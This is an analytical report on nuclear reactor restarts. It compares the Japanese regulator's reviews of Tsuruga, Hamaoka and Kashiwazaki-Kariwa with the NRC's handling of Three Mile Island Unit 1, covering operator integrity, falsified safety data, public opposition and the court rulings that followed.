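A refused company may apply again, and Japan Atomic Power said it intended to, so a refusal is formally not final, as at TMI-1. But GPU Nuclear could plug its corroded tubes, while no company can repair a geological fault. Unless new evidence rules out the fault as a hazard, the refusal will in practice close the reactor permanently.

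### Hamaoka: eleven years of review and a tip-off

The NRA caught the altered data at Tsuruga on its own, but it needed help at Hamaoka. Chubu Electric applied for review of Hamaoka Unit 4 in February 2014 and Unit 3 in June 2015, and had to estimate the strongest shaking the two reactors might face. It told the NRA that it had calculated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and used the set closest to the average as representative.

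In fact the employees had chosen the representative wave first, then picked 19 others that made it look average. This understated the danger, and the paperwork would have looked sound to a reviewer who saw only those 20. Xinhua reported that a committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208.

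Senior managers at Chubu Electric dismissed concerns that people inside the company raised in 2019 and again in 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). A whistleblower then went to the NRA, which investigated for months and suspended the review in December 2025. Chubu Electric made the matter public on 5 January 2026.

The committee's report came out in September. Chubu Electric's president, Kingo Hayashi, and its chair, Satoru Katsuno, resigned, and the company said it would withdraw both applications. On 26 November it sent the industry minister an improvement plan and announced action against seven former executives, as Jiji Press reported in *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). It asked Katsuno to give back half of six months' pay. Hayashi had said in September that the company would apply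 again after reforming itself, so Hamaoka's review will have to start from the beginning.

The committee dated the start of the manipulation to 2012 at the latest, about two years before the first application, so the slowness of the review cannot have caused it. But the committee also found that managers had made an early restart a central business goal and had harshly reprimanded the team handling the application for the delays, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). Staff felt this pressure, and it may well explain why the deception continued.

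The more serious problem is that the NRA's review depends on honest data. Its engineers can challenge a company's assumptions and redo its calculations, and they had more than a decade to do so. But they could not easily see the calculations that Chubu Electric had left out. To catch selective reporting, an agency would have to set the calculation method before the company runs the numbers, require the company to submit every run, or do the calculations itself.

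### Deadlines for the anti-terrorism facilities

The NRA let companies restart reactors before finishing all the required work. Each plant needs a backup site that could cool the reactor and protect its containment if, for instance, terrorists crashed an aircraft into the main buildings. The site has its own equipment for lowering the pressure, injecting water and releasing steam through filters. The agency treated it as an extra layer on top of the other new safety equipment, and allowed companies to run their reactors for a time without one.

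That grace period has always been five years, but the NRA has twice changed when it begins. In 2013 the agency counted from the day the standards took effect, which gave every plant until July 2018. The reviews were slow enough that most companies would have missed that deadline, so the agency began counting from its approval of each reactor's main construction plan.

When companies asked for still more time in 2019, the NRA refused. That April it decided to stop any reactor whose backup was late, and in June it settled the procedure. From the day after the deadline, the reactor has to stay in cold shutdown, with the chain reaction stopped and the water below boiling point. Sendai 1, the first reactor to restart under the new standards, was also the first to stop for missing one of their deadlines, when Kyushu Electric shut it in March 2020. Sendai 2 followed in May, and Mihama 3 in Fukui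 in October 2021. Sendai 1 came back in November 2020, after eight months.

These shutdowns of working reactors were costly, and they were for equipment that the agency itself had agreed was not needed on the first day. Companies learned from them that they still had to meet conditions the agency had postponed. The commissioners at TMI-1 had been less strict when they accepted a last-minute training plan as reasonable progress.

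#### The extension of August 2026

On 26 August 2026 the NRA again moved the start of the five-year period, which now begins when a reactor passes its last pre-use check and enters commercial operation. 埼玉新聞's *原発テロ対策、期限延長決定* (2026), a Japanese newspaper report, called the change a loosening of the rules in practice. Without the change, Onagawa 2, in Miyagi Prefecture, would have had to stop in December 2026. The NRA had received 152 public comments on the proposal, and the revised rule took effect on 11 September.

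There is a reasonable case for the change. The backup matters most while the reactor is running, and under the previous rule a company could use up much of its five years on construction and inspections before the reactor produced any power. Every reactor can now run for the same length of time without the backup. But a company no longer loses anything by leaving the backup until after restart, and some reactors will run for longer without it than the previous rule allowed.

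At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa the new rule has very different effects on two neighbouring reactors:

| | Unit 6 | Unit 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline under the previous rule | 1 September 2029 | 13 October 2025 |
| Deadline under the new rule | April 2031 | no change |
| TEPCO's completion date, as of February 2025 | September 2031 (provisional) | August 2029 |
| Status in late 2026 | running | in cold shutdown |

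The NRA excluded Unit 7 and Tokai 2 because they had already missed their deadlines. Unit 6 gained about 19 months but may still miss its new deadline. TEPCO disclosed on 26 November 2026 that part of the concrete in the main structures was uneven and that it would have to revise the schedule. It did not say which unit's backup was affected or how long the delay would be, 日本時事新聞 reported. If TEPCO misses the new deadline, Unit 6 will have to stop, as Sendai 1 did.

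### Too slow, too lenient, or independent

Critics attacked the NRA from both directions almost from the start. Some called the approval of the 2013 standards hasty. *New regulatory standards allow operations of 60-year-old nuclear reactors* (2013), in the left-wing Japan Press Weekly, objected that nobody had yet determined the cause of the Fukushima accident. Its headline referred to a rule that let a company extend a reactor's 40-year life once, by up to 20 years, after special inspections for wear. The agency's admission about time constraints lends some support to the charge of haste. The complaint about the cause is weaker, since investigators already knew that the plant had lost its power and cooling, and much of the rulebook deals with those failures.

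Supporters of nuclear power complain that the review is slow, and the figures support this. World Nuclear News reported that by September 2026 companies had restarted 15 reactors, while 17 others were at some stage of the review. The companies caused some of the delay, with poor data at Tsuruga, false data at Hamaoka and poor concrete at Tokai. When the regulator asks a company to rule out a geological fault or a larger earthquake, the answer often takes years.

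Florentine Koppenborg, a political scientist, treats the slow pace of restarts as evidence that the NRA is independent. The Liberal Democratic Party returned to power in 2012 intending to restart reactors quickly, yet only six were operating in 2020. In *Nuclear Restart Politics*, Koppenborg (2021) argues that the "nuclear village", the network of the party, the industry ministry and the power companies, still set the country's nuclear goals but had lost control over carrying them out. She attributes this mainly to the NRA and a large increase in lawsuits against reactors. In *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance*, she adds that the agency resisted capture by the industry and raised the companies' safety costs.

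The NRA's refusal to extend the anti-terrorism deadline in 2019 fits her account well, because the companies had asked for relief and the agency shut their reactors instead. The 2026 extension fits it less well, because it came after the government had adopted a policy of making "maximum use" of nuclear power and while Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi was pressing for faster restarts. The timing alone doesn't show that the agency gave in to pressure, and its treatment of Unit 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa suggests that it didn't. The NRA excluded reactors that were already late, which kept Unit 7 shut. If it had included them, TEPCO could have sought to run the unit for five years without the backup.

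## Judging whether the operator can be trusted

American regulators depend on honest companies as much as the NRA did at Hamaoka. James Asselstine, who voted against restarting TMI-1, wrote in 1985 that NRC inspectors could check only a small part of what a company did, so the agency had to rely on the company to tell the truth, carry out its own safety programmes and obey the rules. An operator that could not be trusted to do these things was a danger even if its reactor was sound.

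The NRC spent years on whether the operator of Three Mile Island could be trusted, and the NRA faced the same question about TEPCO when the company applied to restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Neither regulator had an established way to answer it.

### A test without a standard

In March 1980 the commissioners gave the Licensing Board 13 questions about Metropolitan Edison's management, while admitting they had no standards for how a nuclear company should be managed. Most of the questions were about staffing, organisation and resources. Integrity became an issue later, as evidence of dishonesty emerged.

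The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC consider a licence applicant's "character" but does not define the word. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Appeal Board's *Decision (ALAB-772)* (1984) reports that the law's legislative history was no help, and cites a dictionary and Roget's Thesaurus instead.

The commissioners finally set out a test in the restart order, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order CLI-85-09* (1985). They asked whether the company had enough character to run the plant safely and within the rules. The relevant evidence was its candour, truthfulness, willingness to follow requirements and acceptance of responsibility for public safety. They added that they should generally judge such conduct as a pattern, including any corrective action, rather than one act at a time. Asselstine's main complaint was that they had not judged it this way.

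### Cheating in the operators' exams

In April 1981, TMI-1's operators took the new NRC exams they had to pass before restart. That summer, as the Licensing Board was about to rule in the company's favour on management, NRC staff told the Board they were investigating two senior operators for cheating. The Board issued its ruling in August but kept the right to revisit it, and soon appointed a Special Master, a hearing officer, to take evidence.

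The Special Master reported in April 1982 that senior managers had not known of or encouraged the cheating, but were responsible for the poor attitude to the exams that led to it. The Board blamed unclear responsibility for training and a lack of quality checks. It let its favourable ruling stand but required outside audits, surprise inspections of classes and routine sampling of exam answers for signs of copying.

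The company's response was as damaging as the cheating. It promoted Charles Husted, a training instructor, to supervise the training of unlicensed staff after he had failed to cooperate with NRC investigators and had testified flippantly. Managers had also covered up an earlier case. James Floyd, the supervisor of operations at TMI-2, cheated on the company's qualifying tests in 1979, but the station manager still certified to the NRC that he was ready for a licence exam. In November 1984, a federal court convicted Floyd over the incident.

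In May 1984 the Appeal Board reopened the question of training. The Licensing Board had relied on favourable testimony that a panel of outside experts gave before the cheating came to light, and the Appeal Board wanted to know whether the experts still held that opinion. They did, and after a further hearing the Licensing Board found in May 1985 that managers had accepted responsibility for the cheating and that the training was adequate.

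### The falsified leak tests

The most serious misconduct took place at TMI-2 before the accident. The plant's licence allowed no more than one gallon a minute of unexplained leakage from the reactor's cooling system. If the operators measured more and could not reduce it to the limit within four hours, they had to shut down the reactor.

Harold Hartman, a former control-room operator, alleged that operators had been faking the measurement and had destroyed records, and that shift supervisors knew. NRC staff later concluded that some operators had distorted the calculation by adding water or hydrogen to a tank connected to the cooling system, either under indirect pressure from managers or simply to get a passing result.

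The NRC referred the case to the Justice Department in April 1980 and suspended its own inquiry. As a result, the Licensing Board had almost no information about the leak tests when it approved the company's management in 1981. It made its approval subject to the outcome of the criminal investigation. In August 1983 the Appeal Board ordered a hearing on the allegations, but the commissioners put it on hold, partly at the Justice Department's request.

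Metropolitan Edison settled the criminal case on 28 February 1984, and the court accepted its plea the next day. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the company pleaded guilty to one count of failing to maintain an accurate procedure for measuring leakage and no contest to six others, including the charges of manipulating the leakage tests. No trial took place, and the court refused to give the NRC the grand jury's evidence, so the public never got a full account of who had been involved.

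Investigators also looked for falsification at TMI-1, examining 645 tests from the year before the accident. In 38 of them, operators had added water or hydrogen, or had drained and refilled the system, without properly accounting for it. Proper accounting would have put the leakage over the limit in only three of the tests. The investigators found no pattern of falsification and no motive for it. UCS, the campaign group, replied that operators who rarely needed to cheat would rarely do so. That is a fair point about the low number, but TMI-1 had no excessive leakage to hide, and nobody who worked there had made an allegation like Hartman's.

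### The Dieckamp mailgram

The third dispute was about what the company knew during the accident. On the first day, burning hydrogen briefly raised the pressure inside TMI-2's containment from about 3 to 28 pounds per square inch, a sign that the core was damaged. In May 1979 Floyd showed Congressman Morris Udall and others around the control room and said that staff had seen the spike. *The New York Times* reported that he said staff had known of serious damage two days before anyone announced it.

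Dieckamp, the president of parent company GPU, contradicted this in his mailgram to Udall, writing that there was no evidence anyone had interpreted the spike as core damage at the time. Employees gave conflicting accounts. The Appeal Board did not accuse Dieckamp of lying. No party had questioned him about the mailgram at the original hearing, but the judges thought the matter too important to leave unresolved.

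### The staff change their minds about the past

At the 1981 hearing, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff testified that the company's senior managers were probably better than those at other plants they had recently reviewed. The staff reassessed the company in *TMI-1 Restart* (1984), after reviewing nine investigations. They found a pattern of poor attitudes to training and leak tests, inaccurate statements to the agency, reluctance to admit violations and failure to report cheating promptly. If the staff had known about this pattern during the hearing, they would probably have concluded that the company did not meet the standard of reasonable assurance.

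The staff still endorsed restart, because the pattern of misconduct had occurred under Metropolitan Edison, and GPU Nuclear had taken over the licence in January 1982. They weighed that misconduct against GPU Nuclear's performance, its corrective measures and the record of its current senior managers. The people whose integrity was in question no longer worked on TMI-1's operations.

UCS called this position disingenuous because the staff had known about much of the misconduct when they testified. The staff answered that only those who had worked on the leak-test investigation knew whether Hartman's claims were true, and that the Justice Department had asked those people not to share what they knew. The commissioners asked the staff which parts of their testimony they would now change, but the staff didn't say. In their February ruling on further hearings, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's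 *Memorandum and Order CLI-85-2* (1985), the commissioners rebuked the staff for ignoring the question but accepted their conclusion.

### New people and a new structure

GPU had created GPU Nuclear solely to run its nuclear plants. The changes that mattered most to the commissioners came in 1983 and 1984, after the leak tests had begun to threaten the restart. In June 1983 the company promised that, with one exception, nobody licensed to operate TMI-2 before the accident would operate TMI-1. In November it announced three outside directors, who would form a Nuclear Safety and Compliance Committee with its own staff and publish reports on the plants. It also moved Robert Arnold, GPU Nuclear's president, to non-nuclear work. Investigators had found that a reply to the NRC about the accident was inaccurate, and Arnold was one of the two people mainly responsible for it. In February 1984 Dieckamp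 stepped down as chair and chief executive of GPU Nuclear, but he stayed on its board and remained president of the parent company.

The Third Circuit relied on figures that show how far the workforce had changed. Of GPU Nuclear's 12 senior officers, eight had joined the group after the accident, and three of the other four had never been connected with Metropolitan Edison. Among 435 key personnel, 235 had arrived since the accident and another 100 had worked elsewhere in the group. That left about 100, or nearly a quarter, who had worked for the old company. The plant also had far more staff:

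| | Metropolitan Edison before the accident | GPU Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time employees for TMI-1 | 315 | 915 |
| Training staff | 7 | 55 |

In February 1985 the commissioners turned the main promises into binding conditions. No one who had operated TMI-2 or supervised a shift there before the accident could hold a responsible management or operating job at TMI-1 without the commissioners' approval. The same rule applied to several senior managers. The company also had to keep its enlarged board and the safety committee.

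The commissioners made two exceptions. Michael Ross, TMI-1's manager of operations, had also held a licence for TMI-2, but investigators found that he had spent only as much time there as he needed to keep it. Opponents argued that someone so attentive to detail must have known about the leak tests. Brian Mehler, a former TMI-2 shift supervisor, was more likely to have known, but by then he managed radioactive waste, and the commissioners let him stay in that job.

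The company also sought outside opinions. GPU's chair, William Kuhns, asked Hyman Rickover, the admiral who had built the US Navy's nuclear fleet, to assess the company. *Rickover's Assessment of Three Mile Island* (1983) concluded that GPU Nuclear had the competence and integrity to run TMI-1. The company's *Notice to Commission, Appeal Board, Licensing Board and Parties* (1985) told the NRC that the industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had reviewed the plant in November 1984 and found no reason it should not be ready to run safely once its remaining work was done. The commissioners gave the company credit for seeking independent reviews but did not rely on the reviewers' conclusions, because nobody had tested them at a hearing.

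### The refusal of further hearings

Pennsylvania, UCS and the local opponents wanted hearings on the new evidence before any restart. On 25 February 1985 the commissioners refused by three votes to two. They held that the restart case was about whether the plant could be run safely now, and that misconduct by people who had stopped managing or operating it was no longer relevant. They promised a separate hearing on who had taken part in the falsification at TMI-2, but it would not delay TMI-1's restart or cover Kuhns, Dieckamp or anyone else the federal prosecutor had cleared.

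The prosecutor had told the court that the evidence did not indicate that any director or officer of GPU Nuclear had known of the falsification. Asselstine objected that neither the commissioners nor the public could see that evidence. He added that a regulator should ask not only whether crimes were committed, as a prosecutor does, but also whether managers let a bad attitude develop. The majority replied that the prosecutor's statement covered more than criminal guilt. They faulted Kuhns and Dieckamp for having no system for alerting them to such a widespread problem, but would not hold executives responsible for acts they had not known about.

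#### Asselstine's dissent

Asselstine called the planned separate hearing "little more than a sham." He argued that each time misconduct came to light, the majority treated it as a separate problem, accepted the transfer of the people involved and moved on. Nobody had investigated why the company kept breaking rules, and most of the transfers weren't permanent.

In May, Asselstine dissented from the restart order and added that the pattern had continued under GPU Nuclear. Richard Parks, an engineer working for the contractor on the TMI-2 cleanup, had reported safety violations and suffered retaliation. The Labor Department upheld his retaliation complaint, and NRC investigators confirmed the violations and blamed senior GPU Nuclear managers for failing to hold the contractor to account. NRC staff had also told the commissioners that no company was harder to deal with over proof that its electrical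 equipment would survive an accident. Asselstine thought training had improved more because of outside pressure and the threat of further delay than because of any change in the company's attitude.

He also thought the record was incomplete. The majority relied on reorganisations and staff reports that opponents could comment on in writing but could not challenge by questioning witnesses. He accepted that GPU Nuclear might have proved its fitness at another hearing. Without one, he wanted inspectors on site around the clock for at least a year, a state representative with access to safety information, and a director from outside the nuclear industry whom the public would trust. The three outside directors the company had chosen were a nuclear company's chief executive, a professor of nuclear engineering and an energy consultant.

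#### Bernthal's separate view

Frederick Bernthal also voted against the February order, for a different reason. The commissioners were relying on a lot of information from outside an ageing hearing record, and he believed people would accept a restart more readily if they had seen that information tested. He wanted hearings on the staff's change of position, the Parks case and the TMI-1 leak tests, although he thought the law did not require more hearings and that the changes in personnel and attitude offered substantial assurance. In May he said that he had urged his colleagues almost a year earlier to appoint a Special Master to deal with the remaining issues, and that they had spent the year justifying their decision not to.

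He also pointed out, against Asselstine's case, that the same managers ran another reactor, Oyster Creek in New Jersey, and that no commissioner had seriously tried to close it. Bernthal suspected that the doubts about their integrity had "more to do with suspicions than with supportable basis in fact".

#### How well the majority's answer holds up

On the leak tests, the majority reasonably answered that a company acts through its employees, and that the people likely to have falsified the results could no longer run TMI-1. Nunzio Palladino, who chaired the commission, added that the agency had dealt with the failings one by one because they had come to light that way, and that replacing so many managers was more than "shuffling around" individuals.

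That answer is less convincing for events after 1982. The majority acknowledged that GPU Nuclear itself was responsible for violations during the cleanup and for the harassment of Parks. They replied that the Parks case was a single one at TMI-2, that the main official involved had left and that the company had adopted new policies. Each reply is reasonable, but together they are the piecemeal treatment Asselstine described, whereas the commissioners' own test called for judging the pattern.

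The Third Circuit partly agreed with the dissent, finding that the commissioners had relied on material outside the formal hearing record despite saying they had not. It still upheld their decision because nobody disputed the facts about the reorganisation, and because opponents had already had the chance to question Ross, Kuhns and Dieckamp. The court was deciding whether the commissioners had acted arbitrarily, not whether they had judged the company correctly. TMI-1 then ran until 2019 without a serious accident, which supports the commissioners' prediction but can't show whether another hearing would have found something worth correcting.

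### TEPCO: promises, then a ban

The NRA had to consider TEPCO's past because the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi was the one applying to restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. This was true even though Japan's government had taken a controlling stake in TEPCO in 2012 and the company's leaders had changed. TEPCO's record of dishonesty predated the accident. In 2002 it admitted falsifying inspection records, and its chair and president resigned. In early 2017, during the NRA's review, it emerged that TEPCO had known for years that an emergency building at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa might not withstand strong earthquakes and had not properly told the agency.

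Japanese law requires an applicant to have the technical ability to run a reactor. In TEPCO's case, the NRA also asked whether the company was fit to be a nuclear operator. In July 2017 the commissioners questioned its new chair, Takashi Kawamura, and its new president, Tomoaki Kobayakawa, and asked for the company's position on seven points. TEPCO's written promises included completing the decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi, putting safety ahead of profit, doing more than the rules required and making its president responsible for nuclear safety.

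The NRA accepted these answers in September 2017 on condition that TEPCO wrote them into the plant's operating rules. This made the promises legally binding, because the NRA can penalise a company that breaks its approved operating rules, or even stop its reactor. But "putting safety first" is much harder to inspect than a pump or a seawall, and the NRA had to judge TEPCO's sincerity largely from what its executives said and wrote.

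#### The security failures

TEPCO soon fell short of its promises. On 20 September 2020 an employee at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa used a colleague's identity card to enter a control room. Guards had doubts but let the employee through. TEPCO told the NRA's staff the next day, but the staff did not tell the commissioners until January 2021. Meanwhile, on 30 October, the NRA approved the operating rules for Unit 7, including the seven commitments. As at Three Mile Island, the people judging the company's character lacked information that some of their own staff had.

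A worse problem followed. Intruder-detection equipment had broken down in several parts of the site, and TEPCO had not put adequate substitutes in place. In some places an intruder could have gone undetected for more than 30 days. In March 2021 the NRA provisionally rated the failure "red", the most serious of its four levels.

On 14 April 2021 the NRA ordered TEPCO not to move nuclear fuel at the plant. Without loading fuel, TEPCO could not restart a reactor, even though Units 6 and 7 had already passed the main safety review. The order would last until the NRA was satisfied that TEPCO could find and correct security problems without special supervision.

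#### What it took to lift the order

TEPCO replaced the head of its nuclear division and the plant's manager, and moved part of its nuclear headquarters from Tokyo to Niigata. Kobayakawa took a pay cut but stayed on as president. The company repaired its detection equipment and created a security monitoring office that reported directly to the president.

NRA inspectors spent more than two years checking whether the new arrangements worked in practice, using a list of 27 points. In May 2023 the agency found four points still unresolved and kept the order in place. It also revisited its 2017 decision and examined whether TEPCO was keeping the seven commitments. In December the agency's chair, Shinsuke Yamanaka, visited the plant, and the commissioners questioned Kobayakawa again. They found no reason to reverse their earlier judgment that TEPCO was fit to run a reactor. They lifted the order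 on 27 December, but the company still needed Niigata's consent.

### What counted as proof of reform

At Three Mile Island, the strongest evidence of reform was that the company had replaced people. That was a suitable response to the leak tests, because the wrongdoing was in the past and the regulator could identify most of those who might have taken part. A regulator can quickly check who holds which job and can enforce a ban on particular employees. It learns less from these checks about whether the replacements will report bad news or listen to a worker like Parks.

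In 2017 the NRA accepted promises from executives who had only just taken office. By 2023 it had better evidence, because inspectors had spent many months watching employees maintain equipment, check identities and correct mistakes. The inspections took far longer than reviewing an organisation chart, but through them the agency found that four points were still unsatisfactory after the company had changed its managers and procedures.

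The NRC could have done more to judge GPU Nuclear before restart, since the company was already training operators and cleaning up TMI-2. Asselstine drew his most troubling examples from that work. Other evidence could come only from a running reactor, so he wanted the commissioners to vote again after six months at low power.

Both companies also reformed while an idle plant was costing them money. Good conduct under that pressure is weak evidence of how a company will behave once its plant is earning money again. The two regulators therefore kept some control over the operators after restart. GPU Nuclear still needed the commissioners' approval to bring back the barred TMI-2 staff, and TEPCO's seven commitments remained part of its operating rules.

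## Public opposition in Pennsylvania and why it had no veto

Between 1979 and 1985, people who lived near Three Mile Island opposed the restart by joining the NRC's hearings as parties, writing or speaking to the commissioners, voting in a local referendum, appealing to their elected officials and going to court. They won conditions and delays, but nobody in Pennsylvania, including the governor, had the legal power to keep the reactor shut.

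### In the hearings and outside them

Parties to the hearings could question the company's witnesses, but they needed lawyers and engineers to do it well. Three Mile Island Alert, the Harrisburg group, relied on its representative, Louise Bradford, and a volunteer lawyer, Joanne Doroshow. In the spring of 1982, Doroshow told a congressional subcommittee visiting nearby Middletown that the process had been "an exercise in futility for the citizen intervenors", according to the group's newsletter (Three Mile Island Alert, 1982). She complained that the company and the NRC's staff had far more money and expertise, and that they colluded. As an example of collusion, UCS said that lawyers and engineers from both had met in March 1981 to rehearse the company's questioning of NRC witnesses.

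The opponents had some influence, so "futility" was too strong a word. A few weeks later the Special Master reported on the exam cheating and, by Bradford's account, adopted many of the findings her group had proposed. Pennsylvania, which had its own lawyers, also gained something. Asselstine wrote in his dissent that the company acted against employees other than the two operators at the centre of the cheating case only because it wanted to reach a settlement with the state.

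People who were not parties to the proceeding had less influence. In December 1981, about 25 protesters stood outside the NRC's offices in Washington and asked the commissioners to meet the public in central Pennsylvania before deciding. The commissioners held an evening session in Harrisburg in November 1982. Most speakers and most people who wrote in opposed the restart, and many feared for their families' safety.

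### The referendum of May 1982

Lawrence Hochendoner, a member of the elected board that governs Dauphin County, where the plant stands, proposed asking voters about the restart. In Pennsylvania's primary elections on 18 May 1982, Dauphin and two neighbouring counties put a non-binding question on the ballot asking whether voters favoured restarting TMI-1. The question included a statement that the unit "was not involved in the accident", which if anything helped the company.

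Voters rejected the restart by about two to one. The local press counts below, collected in Three Mile Island Alert's *Island Updates* (1982), leave out one precinct that had not yet reported.

| County | Against restart | For restart | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dauphin | 21,905 | 8,740 | 71% |
| Cumberland | 12,570 | 6,748 | 65% |
| Lebanon | 6,113 | 4,552 | 57% |
| Total | 40,588 | 20,040 | 67% |

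York County, across the river from the plant, left the restart question off its ballot. Officials in Goldsboro, a York County borough as close to the reactors as Middletown, put out their own ballot box. Of the 65 people who used it, 50 opposed the restart.

The two sides then argued about turnout. The three counties had 222,091 voters, according to an Associated Press report in the Michigan Daily (1982), so about 27% of them answered the question and 18% voted no. GPU Nuclear's spokesman, John Fidler, included unregistered adults and put the "no" vote at about 10%. He asked why so few people had taken the chance to be heard if stress was so common. Friends & Family of TMI (1982), a residents' group that favoured the restart, told the NRC that the referendum was based on emotion and that the "no" votes in Dauphin fell well short of a majority of the county's 101,000 registered voters. Fewer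 than 9% of Dauphin's registered voters had voted for a restart.

The Associated Press expected turnout of about 25% across the state, so the referendum did not draw unusually many voters. The result is weak evidence of widespread fear across the region, but better evidence that opponents outnumbered supporters among people who voted, even though the company had spent $275,000 on a publicity campaign.

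Lebanon had the narrowest margin of the three counties, and money may explain some of the difference. Metropolitan Edison had far more customers there than in Dauphin or Cumberland, and it argued that restarting TMI-1 would save it from buying expensive replacement power. Another company supplied nearly all of Dauphin and Cumberland, so people there bore the risk without the prospect of lower bills.

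### Governor Thornburgh's conditions

Dick Thornburgh, Pennsylvania's Republican governor, opposed an early restart for six years but never asked the NRC to close TMI-1 for good. Days before the referendum, he said his answer to an immediate restart would be "a clear and resounding 'no'". He would not rule out agreeing to one later, and he thought a yes-or-no vote was too simple for the problem.

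The governor's objections changed as new facts came out. In a letter to NRC chair Palladino (Pennsylvania Office of the Governor, 1983), he worried that operators who had cheated might run the plant and that the cleanup of TMI-2 might be unsafe. He was also concerned that the NRC's own staff had begun to doubt the company's integrity.

A year later the commissioners asked the parties whether to lift the shutdown order. In another letter, the Pennsylvania Office of the Governor (1984) set two conditions for a vote. Thornburgh wanted a guarantee of enough money to finish cleaning up TMI-2, and adequate assurances from the NRC that TMI-1 could run safely.

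Thornburgh argued that the first condition was also about safety, because TMI-2 might deteriorate while the cleanup was delayed. The two reactors stood less than 200 yards apart, so a release of radiation from TMI-2 might force the staff to abandon TMI-1 while it was running. The electricity industry had pledged $192 million for the cleanup in 1981, but then decided to pay nothing until individual companies had promised $100 million. The companies were still $17 million short.

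Palladino had already told Thornburgh that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no legal authority to make the restart depend on cleanup funding. In a July 1984 reply, he added that the hearings had covered whether the cleanup endangered TMI-1. The state had questioned witnesses but offered no direct evidence on the subject, had asked for findings on only two narrow points, and had not appealed. This was a good answer on procedure but a weaker one on substance, because Thornburgh was worried about delays that had grown worse since the hearings.

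By then the industry's trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, had dropped the $100 million requirement. It later promised $25 million a year for six years, and in May 1985 the commissioners judged that this share of the funding was reasonably assured. Thornburgh's pressure may have helped, though the NRC had also told its staff in June 1984 to look for ways to compel faster progress. The commissioners held the vote even though the governor and both of Pennsylvania's US senators still wanted it postponed for more hearings on the company's competence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Decision to restart reactor at Three Mile Island is symbolic win*.

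### Why the state could not refuse

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the federal government regulates the radiation safety of reactors, and states may regulate them only for other purposes. The Supreme Court applied that division on 20 April 1983 in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. It let California ban new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste, but only because it accepted that the state's concern was economic. It said a state could not impose such a ban for safety reasons. Pennsylvania's main objections, to the operators, the equipment and the danger from TMI-2, were all about safety.

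The state did have power over electricity prices, but its use of that power gave the company another reason to restart. In January 1982 Pennsylvania's Public Utility Commission approved a plan for customers to contribute $37.5 million to the cleanup, on condition that TMI-1 returned to service. Dauphin County's board objected to tying the cleanup money to the restart.

One argument against a local veto is that it would have let voters overrule engineers on an engineering question. The Third Circuit pointed out in 1985 that Congress had chosen to encourage nuclear power and had made the NRC independent of outside control, knowing that some of its decisions would be unpopular. But the five commissioners in Washington were also deciding how much risk was acceptable, and the people living beside the plant had at least as good a claim to be heard on that question as the commissioners did.

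Before the referendum, Palladino had said that the result would affect the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's decisions. In its restart order three years later, the commission called such votes "a valuable indication of public concern" but said that it was "not a legislative body". The commissioners wrote that public concerns ordinarily became government action through laws passed by elected legislatures, and that Congress had confined the commission to judging safety. This position was legally consistent, but it left the vote little of the influence Palladino had promised. The only response to public concern that the commissioners described was trying to explain their reasons fully.

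### Could fear count as harm?

People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), an association of Harrisburg-area residents, tried to establish that the law required the NRC to weigh public distress. It argued that a restart would cause severe psychological harm. It said residents had suffered anxiety, a sense of helplessness, skin rashes and aggravated ulcers since the accident, and a running reactor would constantly remind them of it. PANE also argued that the surrounding towns would decline as businesses, doctors and teachers stayed away. The NRC invited arguments on these issues in August 1979 but decided not to take evidence on them, and PANE sued.

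On 7 January 1982, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for PANE. The judges agreed with the NRC that the Atomic Energy Act did not require it to consider these claims, but relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions. They reasoned that NEPA covers effects on health, including psychological health.

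In an *Amended Judgment*, the court told the NRC to determine whether significant new circumstances had arisen since it first studied TMI-1's environmental effects, and to prepare a supplementary study if they had. This gave PANE a right to have the harm examined, but the NRC could still have approved the restart afterwards. The plant's owner appealed, warning that opponents could use the same argument against dams, highways and military bases.

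The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling on 19 April 1983. In the Court's opinion, printed in Environmental Law Reporter as *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), Justice William Rehnquist accepted that NEPA can cover psychological health and that the harm PANE feared might occur. He rejected the claim because of how the harm would come about.

Rehnquist wrote that NEPA is about the physical environment. An agency has to consider an effect only if it has a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a physical change, much as a person suing over an injury must show that the defendant's act was a close enough cause. Restarting TMI-1 would release low-level radiation, produce fog from the cooling towers and warm the Susquehanna River, and the NRC had studied all three effects. The harm to PANE's members would come from their perception of a risk of another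 accident. Because a risk is not itself a physical change, Rehnquist held that it made the chain of causes too long for NEPA to cover.

Rehnquist also objected on practical grounds that agencies would need psychiatric experts and would struggle to tell people made ill by fear from people upset by a policy they disagreed with. The appeals court had thought PANE's case special because the harm was so severe and followed a real accident. He replied that the gravity of a harm does not change its character, and that NEPA deals with the future effects of future actions.

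The reasoning fits a law about the physical environment, but it oddly required the NRC to consider fog from the cooling towers and not illness caused by fear of the plant. Rehnquist wrote that people should take disagreements over policy to the political process. The NRC's commissioners later said they could not act as a legislature either, so only Congress could have kept TMI-1 shut because of public fear.

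### The appeals of 1985

Three Mile Island Alert petitioned the Third Circuit within minutes of the commissioners' vote on 29 May 1985. Pennsylvania, UCS and the Aamodts also sued. On 7 June the court issued a stay, which kept the reactor shut while it considered the case. It heard arguments on 27 June and ruled for the NRC on 27 August.

The judges could overturn the restart only if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. To force the NRC to hear new evidence, the opponents had to clearly show abuse or extraordinary circumstances. The court accepted that the opponents could reasonably infer that Michael Ross, TMI-1's operations manager, had known about the falsified leak tests. But other conclusions were also reasonable, so the commissioners were entitled to reach one of them.

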